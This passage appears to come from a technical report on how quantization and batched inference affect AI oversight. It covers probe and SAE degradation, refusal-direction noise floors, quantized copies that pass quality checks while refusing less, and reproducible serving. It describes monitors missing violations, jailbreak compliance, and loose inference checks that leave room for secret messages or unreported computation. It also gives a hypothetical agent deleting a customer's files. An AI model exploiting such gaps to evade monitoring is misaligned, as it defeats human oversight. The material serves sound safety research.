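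A probe can work even when many features blur, partly because it combines many readings. Suppose 100 features all carry the same signal, each with rounding noise as large as the signal. By the formula above, each has a correlation of 0.71 with its original self, so all of them would count as degraded in Duan's SAE study. Adding them together makes the signal 100 times larger but the noise only 10 times larger, because independent errors partly cancel. The sum then has a correlation of 0.995 with its original value. Real rounding errors aren't fully independent, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

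The two studies also set different standards. A feature counted as surviving only if it closely followed its original pattern across all the text, while a probe only had to keep ranking positive examples above negative ones. Their results agree at 8 bits, where nearly all the features survived and the probes hardly changed. They appear to conflict at 4 bits, but there the SAE study used plain round-to-nearest quantization and the probe study used less damaging methods. Testing both tools on the same 4-bit copies would show how much of the difference comes from the quantization method.

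Duan attributes the difference between quantization and fine-tuning to their different aims. Quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, which also tends to keep its activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such constraint and can change the activations substantially, even when they still contain the information the probe reads. Probes that Duan retrained on the altered models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance.

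QLoRA did the most damage, even though its 4-bit format did almost none on its own. Duan attributes this to adapting an already quantized model, but doesn't identify the mechanism. The additional weights may learn to compensate for rounding errors as well as to do the new task, which would move the activations further. Some of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA may also come from the training data, because the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data while QLoRA used only the safety data.

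These results are encouraging for live monitoring, but the probes in the main tests read only the prompt, before the model had written anything. Monitors for agents also need to read what the model does after the prompt. In a small check of 12 cases, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

Duan tested a cheaper repair than retraining the probe on new labelled examples. It moves the altered model's activations back to where the probe expects them:

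1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original model and the altered one.
2. Record both sets of activations at the layer the probe reads.
3. Fit a mathematical map that turns each altered activation into something close to its original counterpart.
4. When monitoring the altered model, pass its activations through the map before giving them to the old probe.

Fitting the map doesn't require anyone to label prompts as harmful, because the original model's activations serve as the target. Of 216 cases, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and the map repaired the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the actual recovery was much better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and after repair they scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original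 model. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations so that they no longer matched, the resulting maps made the probes worse.

The updates Duan names in this test are forms of fine-tuning, so the test is only indirect evidence about quantization. Quantization moves the activations much less, so there is little reason to expect its effects to be harder to undo. The method requires the original model, which a developer normally has but an outside auditor may not. Developers still have to measure a probe's accuracy after each change. Duan also trained a predictor that ranks probes by their risk of failure, so a developer with limited time can first check those most likely to fail.

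### Measuring whether a direction has moved

Many tools that read a model's internals depend on a direction in activation space. A common way to find one is to average the model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. To see whether quantization has changed the direction, researchers calculate it in both the original and quantized models and take the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical.

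Varshney (2026) argues in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that readers can't interpret such a figure without knowing how much the estimate varies by chance. Different prompts give slightly different averages, so two estimates from the same unchanged model won't match perfectly. Varshney calls their expected agreement the noise floor.

Suppose a researcher has n harmful and n harmless prompts, splits each set in half and calculates the direction once from each half. Let δ be the true distance between the two averages, σ the spread of each activation value within a class, and d the number of values in an activation. The noise in each estimate adds 4 × d × σ² / n to its expected squared length, which would otherwise be δ². The errors in the two halves are independent, so they don't contribute to the expected overlap between the estimates, which stays at δ². Dividing the overlap by the squared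 length gives:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/k), where k = n × ρ² / d and ρ = δ / σ

More prompts or a clearer separation between the classes raises the floor. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with activations of 1,536 values, Varshney measured ρ at 61.33 in the layer with the clearest separation. With 89 prompts of each kind:

- k = 89 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 217.9
- expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/217.9) ≈ 0.982

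Chance alone would put two estimates of the direction from the same model about 11 degrees apart. Varshney compared the original model's direction with those of its quantized copies. The angle was less than one degree at 8 bits (cosine 0.9999) and about 15 degrees at 4 bits (cosine 0.9647).

The 4-bit figure is below the floor, but quantization might only have made the estimate noisier. Varshney therefore measured the floor again inside each quantized model. In the 4-bit copy, random halves agreed with an average cosine of 0.9803 and a standard deviation of 0.0052. Varshney reported a rotation only if the cosine was more than two standard deviations below that average, or below 0.9699. The 4-bit direction's cosine was 0.9647, so it counted as rotated.

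At 8 bits, Varshney reports only that there was no detectable movement. The cosine can be higher than the floor because both directions came from the same 89 pairs of prompts, so they share most of their sampling error, which cancels. Using the same prompts also makes the test conservative, and it could miss a small rotation. But an angle of under one degree between directions from the same prompts makes a large rotation unlikely.

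The same problem affects published results. An earlier study of Llama-2-7B reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of the original and quantized models, but did not give the number of prompts. Varshney estimated that with 512 prompts of each kind, the floor for a model of that size would be 0.992 on one assumption and 0.997 on another, so the published figure could be slightly above or below it.

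Even a definite rotation may not matter much in practice. Varshney's 15-degree rotation means that a direction taken from the original model is no longer exact, but an overseer can't infer from it how many violations a monitor using that direction would miss. Varshney tested whether such directions still control the quantized model, but withheld the success rates because the automatic method for identifying refusals had not been checked against human judgement.

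### Moving the threshold or retraining the probe

A probe needs a threshold as well as a direction, so someone has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Quantization can make that threshold less reliable, either by adding roughly the same amount to every score or by weakening the signal relative to the noise.

AUC can't detect the first problem at all. If every score falls by 2 points, positive examples still rank above negative ones exactly as before, so AUC doesn't change, but many violations may now fall below the old threshold. Varshney demonstrated this with artificial data:

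| Change to the signal | AUC | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% |
| Weakened to 60% of its strength | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Weakened to 30% of its strength | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% |

After the large shift, choosing a new threshold recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy that a fully retrained probe recovered. In the two cases with weakened signals, it recovered only 17 and 37 per cent, because no threshold can separate two groups whose scores overlap. A retrained probe can do better by relying more on the parts of the activation that still carry information. In the artificial data, the retrained probe regained the original accuracy under the milder weakening and fell just short of it under the severe one.

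To tell the two problems apart, Varshney recommends running the same inputs through both models and plotting the quantized scores against the originals. If the points lie on a line with a slope of 1 but are consistently too high or too low, the scores have shifted and the developer can move the threshold. A slope below 1 suggests the signal has weakened. In the artificial data, a signal weakened to 60 per cent of its strength produced a slope of 0.69.

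The tiny losses in AUC in Duan's probe study are therefore good evidence that quantization preserves the ranking of examples, but they don't show that the old alarm thresholds still work. Duan recorded how many violations the probes caught at low false alarm rates, but the published results are grouped by probe type and combine quantization with fine-tuning. A developer who quantizes a monitored model should therefore count missed violations and false alarms at the threshold it uses. If the probe only needs a new threshold, this is easy to fix.

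### Smaller copies for outside researchers

Quantization could also help oversight by letting more people study a model. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internals of commercial models, but many companies publish their models' weights, and the main obstacle to studying those models is hardware.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions change a model's internal processing, ran 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Its two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, each needed two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips and took 12 to 20 hours. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 35 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for the consumer card, but it should fit on one 48-gigabyte card. Kadadekar (2026) rented such a card for $0.77 an hour for *Quality Is Not a Safety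 Proxy Under Quantization*.

Some researchers already study the internals of quantized models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which examines how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, reports internal measurements from 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and several smaller models. It also compares some of its 4-bit results with results from 16-bit versions of the same models, a sensible precaution when drawing conclusions about the originals.

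That precaution reduces the saving. Kadadekar ran small models on a laptop with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, but had to rent the larger card to compare the activations of original and quantized 7-billion-parameter models, because the original alone needs about 14 gigabytes. A researcher who can run only the quantized copy can't easily check whether a finding also holds for the original, although someone with better hardware could repeat the key measurements.

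A partial solution is to quantize only the parts of the network that aren't under study. *PAHQ* (2025) does this for circuit discovery, the search for the components that produce a particular behaviour. It tests one connection at a time, keeping that connection at high precision and the rest of the network at low precision. This speeds up the search while limiting rounding error in the measurement.

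Researchers can also fit their tools directly to the quantized model. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, did this with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They calculated separate vectors for the original, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarities with the original vectors were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. By Varshney's argument, researchers need a noise floor to tell whether these differences are real, but the new vectors can be useful without matching the old ones.

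The vectors fitted at 8 bits changed the tone of the model's writing, with about the same loss of maths ability as in the original. The result at 4 bits was inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade also found that 4-bit quantization cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent before any steering, so an auditor studying that copy would be studying a noticeably less able model. Quantization can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. The 4-bit copy is the right one to study if customers use it too, but the findings may not apply to customers who use the original.

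Some of the largest open models are published already quantized. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the company applied 4-bit rounding to most of this trillion-parameter model during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with it, and that all its benchmark results come from the 4-bit version. The programmer and AI blogger Willison noted that the download was 594 gigabytes, against 1.03 terabytes for its predecessor, which has about as many parameters. Moonshot AI's newer model, described in *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters and also comes with 4-bit weights.

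Auditors of such a model can train their tools on the version that people use, so they don't have to worry about whether tools from a 16-bit original still work. The interpretability company Goodfire has done this with Kimi K2 Thinking. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes of data, and training an SAE on them. Goodfire could then alter the model's reasoning by turning individual features up or down. Goodfire does not present this as a test of quantization, but the result shows that an SAE can find usable features in a very large model with 4-bit weights.

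Even so, each copy of the model ran on eight data-centre chips, and ten such machines needed about six hours to collect the activations. Kimi K3 would take about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, more than the memory of seventeen 80-gigabyte chips. Quantization therefore widens access most for models of roughly 30 to 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes instead of 64, so it fits on a consumer card instead of a data-centre chip. A 70-billion-parameter model needs one 48-gigabyte card instead of two data-centre chips.

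*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of interpretability tools on quantized models as preliminary, with separate studies each looking at a single task or behaviour. The easiest way for a developer to help would be to publish a set of the original model's activations along with the quantized weights. Outside researchers could then run the same prompts through the quantized model and measure how far its activations had moved. They could also fit a realignment map without running the original model.

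## Quantization and safety tests run on the original model

Quantization can also change what a model does, including which requests it refuses. Many developers run safety tests at full precision, compress the model, and then check that the copy still summarises text and answers questions about as well as before. If it does, they assume the safety results still apply. Ferrara (2026) observes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers rarely recheck the compressed version, even though it is the one people use.

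Some developers compare the copy with the original more directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing a 4-bit release by how closely its next-token probabilities matched the original's over 2.1 million tokens of agent work. This is a sensible way to choose between rounding methods, but an average over so much text could hide a change in refusals, because whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply.

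### Ten copies that kept their quality and refused less

Kadadekar tested the shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Forty use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 2. The other eleven are 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies. Six of the 51 served as baselines for the 45 compressed copies.

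Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarising and writing code. BERTScore compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L compares the wording, and a third score measures coherence. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), truthfulness and social bias.

A copy counts as a "hidden-danger" case if its quality drops by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusals drop by at least 10. If quality drops by between 2 and 5 points, the case is "near-hidden". Nine copies met the first definition and one met the second:

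| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
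| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The original Llama 3.2 1B refused 93.6 per cent of the time, the AWQ copy 31.8 per cent and the GPTQ copy 25.5 per cent. Both copies scored better than the original on BERTScore, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have preferred either of them.

In other models, quality and refusals fell together. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost about 13 points of BERTScore as well as many refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so no single rule for inferring safety from quality would work for all six models.

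The GGUF copies did better, with no hidden-danger cases at Q4_K_M (the 4-bit level) or above. One 4-bit GGUF copy, of Phi-2, failed because its truthfulness score changed by 11 points, on a test of only 50 questions. Kadadekar treats the 5-bit level as the lowest that caused no rejections, but still recommends reviewing each model.

### How far refusals really fell

The refusal figures in the table match those in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a working report on the same data, which counted refusals by searching answers for about 15 standard phrases. This method misses refusals that are worded differently. When a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the answers instead, the original Llama 3.2 1B refused 100 per cent of the time, the AWQ copy 62.6 per cent and the GPTQ copy 55.7 per cent. These drops of 37 and 44 points are smaller than those in the table but still serious.

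The three GGUF cases look much less serious by this measure, with refusals falling by 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all below the 10-point threshold. The judge measured changes of less than 3 points in GGUF copies at 4 bits or above, although the phrase search had recorded a fall of about 10 points for one of them, Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits. The exact sizes are uncertain because Kadadekar lists larger judge-measured changes for some formats, including one of 56.8 points for AWQ.

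Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers as a check on Gemma, the original judge. The two agreed on 89.9 per cent of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. This makes an error peculiar to Gemma less likely, but it doesn't validate the phrase counts. Both judges could also make the same mistakes, and nobody checked their labels against human ones.

Differences in software may explain part of the gap between formats. The GGUF copies ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in another, and the 16-bit baselines seem to have run in the same program as the GGUF copies. AWQ and GPTQ both raised Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore by more than 8 points, which is suspicious because rounding seldom improves a model that much. Banterhearts suggests that a model that stops refusing writes longer and more fluent answers, but the quality tests used ordinary tasks, which gave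 the model little to refuse.

### Why internal measurements missed the dangerous copies

Kadadekar also examined the activations of 17 of the models, including 16-bit originals and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. In every copy, the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts in the activations, had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's. There is no noise floor to help interpret that figure, but it didn't distinguish the copies that had stopped refusing from the others.

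One possible reason is that activations can move along a direction while the direction stays the same. If every harmful prompt scored lower on it, the model might refuse less often, but the cosine would not change. Kadadekar also found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was equally true of the safe copies, so it couldn't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Neither could changes in the model's confidence or in its uncertainty about the first token, although 17 models are too few to detect a weak relationship.

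Measuring how far a model moves along the refusal direction isn't enough to tell whether quantization has changed its safety behaviour. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that one 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal and became more likely to continue a harmful reply already started for it. A copy in another 4-bit format moved about three-quarters as far, but its behaviour didn't change.

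Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. Damaged copies tended to open their refusals in more varied ways and to make them longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four changes from the original:

score = w₁ × C₁ + w₂ × C₂ + w₃ × C₃ + w₄ × C₄

The index combines the changes in the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening (C₁), the share with a unique opening (C₂), the overall variety of openings (C₃), and average length (C₄). Each is scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights reflect how closely each feature tracked lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index classified 23 of the 45 copies as low-risk and flagged the other 22, including all ten dangerous ones, for direct testing.

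This screen can help a developer decide which copies to test first, but it can't establish that the others are safe. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoff using the same 45 copies, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 per cent. Some of the success may also come from how refusals were counted, because when a copy still refuses but in new words, a phrase search misses those refusals and the copy scores higher on the index. The screen also needs the model's answers to harmful requests, so a developer using it has already done much of the work of a refusal test.

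### Other studies find smaller and less consistent changes

Kaya tested one of the same models, Llama 3.2 3B, on 400 jailbreak prompts. The AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often, whereas Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points in both formats. The two studies used different prompts and quantization software, so the format alone is a poor guide to how a particular copy will behave.

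The default 4-bit copy in Kaya's study complied with 34.8 per cent of the jailbreaks, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original model. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights in some copies and added random noise of equal size to others. These changes moved behaviour in both directions, and their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors also reversed their estimated effect on behaviour. The exact pattern of rounding therefore matters, as well as its size. Adding only half the real error made the model comply 5.8 points less often but barely changed how well it predicted text, so a quality check would probably have missed the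 change in compliance.

Rounding changed what some models agreed to do, even though nobody had trained them towards a new aim. A length penalty, by contrast, may remove a disclosure from a reasoning trace without changing how the model acts.

Other studies disagree about how common the problem is. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also reports little change for Gemma-7B in English, where the share of safe answers was 92.9 per cent for the original model, 93.7 with AWQ and 93.4 with GPTQ.

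But other studies have found failures that a quality test would miss. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B followed instructions in 82.3 per cent of cases, against 83.3 for the original, while its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7 to 53.7 per cent. However, the copy's success rate fell by 8.3 points on a test drawn from real users' requests, so a developer with a broader quality check might have noticed a problem. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical accuracy better than any other model tested, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 per cent.

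Quantization may weaken safety less in larger models. In *MOMAT* (2026), it raised the success rate of attacks by 3.0 to 4.4 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered it on one with 13 billion. Ferrara tested models of up to 31 billion parameters and found that compressed copies still refused harmful requests. About a quarter of their open-ended answers contained unprompted stereotypes, but this share hardly varied with the level of compression, and Ferrara is cautious about saying compression increases bias.

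Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou got a less reassuring result in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, where they compressed the stored context instead of the weights. They tested eleven models of up to 72 billion parameters and found no precision that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent.

These results support Kadadekar's narrower claim that good quality scores can't replace a safety test, but they don't justify treating every AWQ or GPTQ copy as dangerous. They are also weak evidence about the largest models, since Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is almost 40 times the size of the largest model tested. Kadadekar used only single-turn English prompts, so the study can't show how compression affects an agent over a long task.

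### Building safety into the compression

Ordinary quantization methods give refusals no special weight. Several newer methods try to correct this. *Q-resafe* (2025) repairs the model after quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that repairing the model afterward requires extra curated data, and instead adds a safety term to the quantization objective.

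*Q-realign* (2026) keeps each layer's activations close to the original model's on harmless prompts, which preserves ability. On malicious prompts, it pushes the activations away from the harmless region so that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart more easily. This could restore refusals, but it deliberately moves the activations that a monitoring probe reads, so a developer who uses it should test the probe again.

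*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* uses 20 prompts to diagnose how a model fails when its KV cache is compressed, and reports recovering up to 97 per cent of the lost alignment without retraining. All these methods improve the chance of preserving refusals, but developers still need to test the finished copy.

### What it costs to test each copy

A basic refusal test is cheap. Kadadekar spent about 35 GPU-hours generating answers for the safety tests and 15 judging them, or roughly one hour for each of the 51 combinations. At the $0.77 an hour Kadadekar paid for a rented card, each combination cost less than a dollar to test. Making each AWQ or GPTQ copy took about as long as testing it. The audit that Xu and colleagues propose takes 35 minutes.

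The test has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. When the original and the copy answer the same prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

margin = 2 × √(share of prompts whose outcome changes / number of prompts)

In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama 3.2 3B, the outcome changed on 67 of 400 prompts (about 17 per cent), which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Halving that margin would take 1,600 prompts. Developers should compare overall rates, because individual answers change easily. In another of Kaya's tests, the judged outcome changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts even for 8-bit copies, which showed no significant overall shift.

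Full safety evaluations cost far more than this, but some are cheaper to run on a compressed model. Suppose a set of tests costs $100,000 on the original and half as much on a 4-bit copy. A developer who releases the original and three such copies would pay $250,000 to test everything. A developer who releases only one 4-bit copy could run the whole set on it for $50,000, and the results would apply directly to what customers use. Compression lowers only the computing cost, because human testers need just as long with a compressed model.

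When there are several copies, a reasonable compromise is to run the resource-intensive tests on the most widely used one and a paired refusal test on each of the others, then test more fully wherever the refusal rates differ. Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision and configuration tested. Evaluations should also identify the exact file, because Kaya found that two copies with the same number of bits per weight can behave differently.

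## Batched serving and getting the same output twice

Developers who test the exact file that customers use may still get different output when they repeat a run. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most services pick each token at random according to its probability. Developers can remove that randomness by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely token. Even then, the same prompt often gets different answers on an ordinary server.

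Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

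### How group size changes a sum

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1242.

- **One number at a time:** 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1230.
- **In pairs:** 1230 + 4 again rounds to 1230, but 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

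A language model computes a huge number of sums for each token, and the serving software orders the additions for speed. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains how the order depends on batching. If a chip is handling only one request, it may split each sum between two processors, as in the second calculation. If it is handling four requests, both processors are already busy, so each adds up whole sums from start to finish, as in the first. The same request can therefore lead to different rounding depending on how many requests the chip is handling.

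On a busy server, the number of requests processed together changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, and customers can't see it. The words in other people's requests usually don't affect the output. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, changed them and never found an effect. Running the same group of requests again also usually gives the same result. Cankaya found randomness only in some routines that unpack quantized weights, including the 4-bit weights of Kimi K2 Thinking. In these routines, the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

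### One near-tie can change the whole answer

These rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. Suppose a model scores "Queens" at 20.01 and "New" at 20.00. If a different order of addition lowers the first score by 0.02, the model picks "New". It then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may differ even if rounding doesn't change any later choice.

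Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of steps across five models. They counted steps only up to the first divergence in each run. If every token had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing, a 100-token answer would come out the same 61 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer less than 1 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because how often tokens are nearly tied depends on the text, but longer outputs are clearly harder to repeat.

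Differences between runs matter most for models that write long reasoning traces. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a trace can lead to a different chain of thought. A monitor might therefore find an admission in one run and none in the next, even with the same model and prompt.

A model's overall results vary much less than its text. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. Someone measuring the model's overall maths ability can ignore these differences, but someone investigating one of those 33 answers can't.

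### Making outputs repeatable, and what it costs

Batch-invariant computation uses the same order of addition for every group size. In the example above, the chip would always add in pairs, even when splitting the sum no longer saves time. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical.

The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds on an ordinary server and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary server.

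Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta feature. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says its version is off by default and also works with random sampling. The user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and repeating the request with the same seed returns the same answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch invariance into both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of generating text this way as negligible.

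Independent measurements in 2026 showed much larger slowdowns for the two open-source programs. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent with vLLM's deterministic mode. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the two modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving, although some of the worst results came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

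Several newer methods avoid much of this cost:

- **Detent** keeps the fast routines but stops the server from switching between them when the group size changes. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving. However, a developer has to tune it for the expected traffic, and in one test the settings for a different kind of traffic took more than four times as long as the right ones.
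- **CoRun** fills every group up to a fixed size with dummy entries. In one test, a generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant routines. It works best on busy servers, since a nearly empty group wastes most of the work.
- **LLM-42** generates text normally, then recomputes it in groups of a fixed size and redoes any part that differs. It does this only for requests that need repeatable output.
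- **MarginGate** also checks after the fact, but only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. This was 15 to 19 per cent of steps on two models and about half on a third.

Ordinary batching clearly hurts oversight, but the results for Detent suggest that developers can now undo that harm while adding well under a fifth to the time per token. Detent's largest test model had 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown for the biggest commercial models is less certain.

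### When only an exact rerun will do

Investigators need an exact rerun when they are asking about one particular output. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files and an investigator suspects that a sentence in its instructions was the cause. The investigator could rerun the agent without that sentence. If the agent no longer deletes the files, that is useful evidence only if it reliably deletes them when rerun with the original instructions. Otherwise the change might be due to batching. Even with exact reruns, the investigator should try several edits, because an irrelevant change in wording can also tip a near-tie.

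Rerunning a prompt on an ordinary server is a poor way to check a log. In the Feynman test, no answer appeared in more than 7.8 per cent of runs, so a rerun would have been unlikely to reproduce the logged answer, and a mismatch would not have shown that the log was wrong.

Investigators don't necessarily need batch-invariant software. Cankaya found that ordinary serving programs can repeat a past output bit for bit if the operator has recorded:

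- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the server used
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in the group at each step.

The first four seldom change, and the last is a single number per step. Some servers process new prompts and ongoing answers together, and their operators must also log the lengths of the texts in the group. Reproducing randomly sampled output also requires the seed, and rerunning an agent requires restoring its stored memory and tool results. Logging all this adds little overhead, but an operator who starts only after an incident can't recover the missing details.

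Exact reruns also help people check evaluations. An outside group can confirm a published result question by question instead of only comparing averages. A developer comparing a model with its quantized copy can rule out batching as the reason an answer changed.

A third use is to confirm that a logged output came from the stated model. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that a digital fingerprint of the prompt, scores and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip. An older type of chip gave very slightly different scores. A checker therefore needs matching hardware or a way to imitate it. Cankaya built a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters.

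An approximate check is often enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs the logged text through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measures, at each position, how far the logged token scored below the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Rounding causes only a few small gaps, and more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. A different model causes more and larger gaps. With 300 tokens of output, this method could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly.

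That is good enough to catch a provider that has quietly switched to a cheaper version. It is less reliable against an operator who is trying to hide something. Cankaya points out that any tolerance for small mismatches leaves room for secret messages or unreported computation, and that an exact check removes this excuse. The checker can work from a random sample:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number checked)

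If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### When repeated sampling is enough

Many safety questions are about how often a model does something, such as refusing harmful requests or hiding a mistake. For these, statistical reproducibility is enough, and cheaper serving helps because it pays for more test runs. The standard error, which measures how far an estimated rate typically falls from the true one, is:

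standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs)

If the true rate is 10 per cent, 100 runs give a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and 400 runs give 1.5 points. A developer whose serving costs fall by three quarters could therefore halve the standard error on the same budget.

Exact repeatability reduces that gain. If it doubles the cost of each run, a budget for 400 ordinary runs covers only 200 repeatable ones, and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points. If it adds 17 per cent, the top of Detent's range, the standard error rises only to about 1.6. A developer who only wants an average should still choose the cheaper runs.

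If a developer repeats one prompt 400 times with the same seed on a batch-invariant server, all 400 answers will be the same and give no more information than one. With 400 different seeds, the developer gets a proper sample and can still repeat any run exactly. The developer should also vary the prompts, because 400 answers to one prompt reveal little about how the model handles others.

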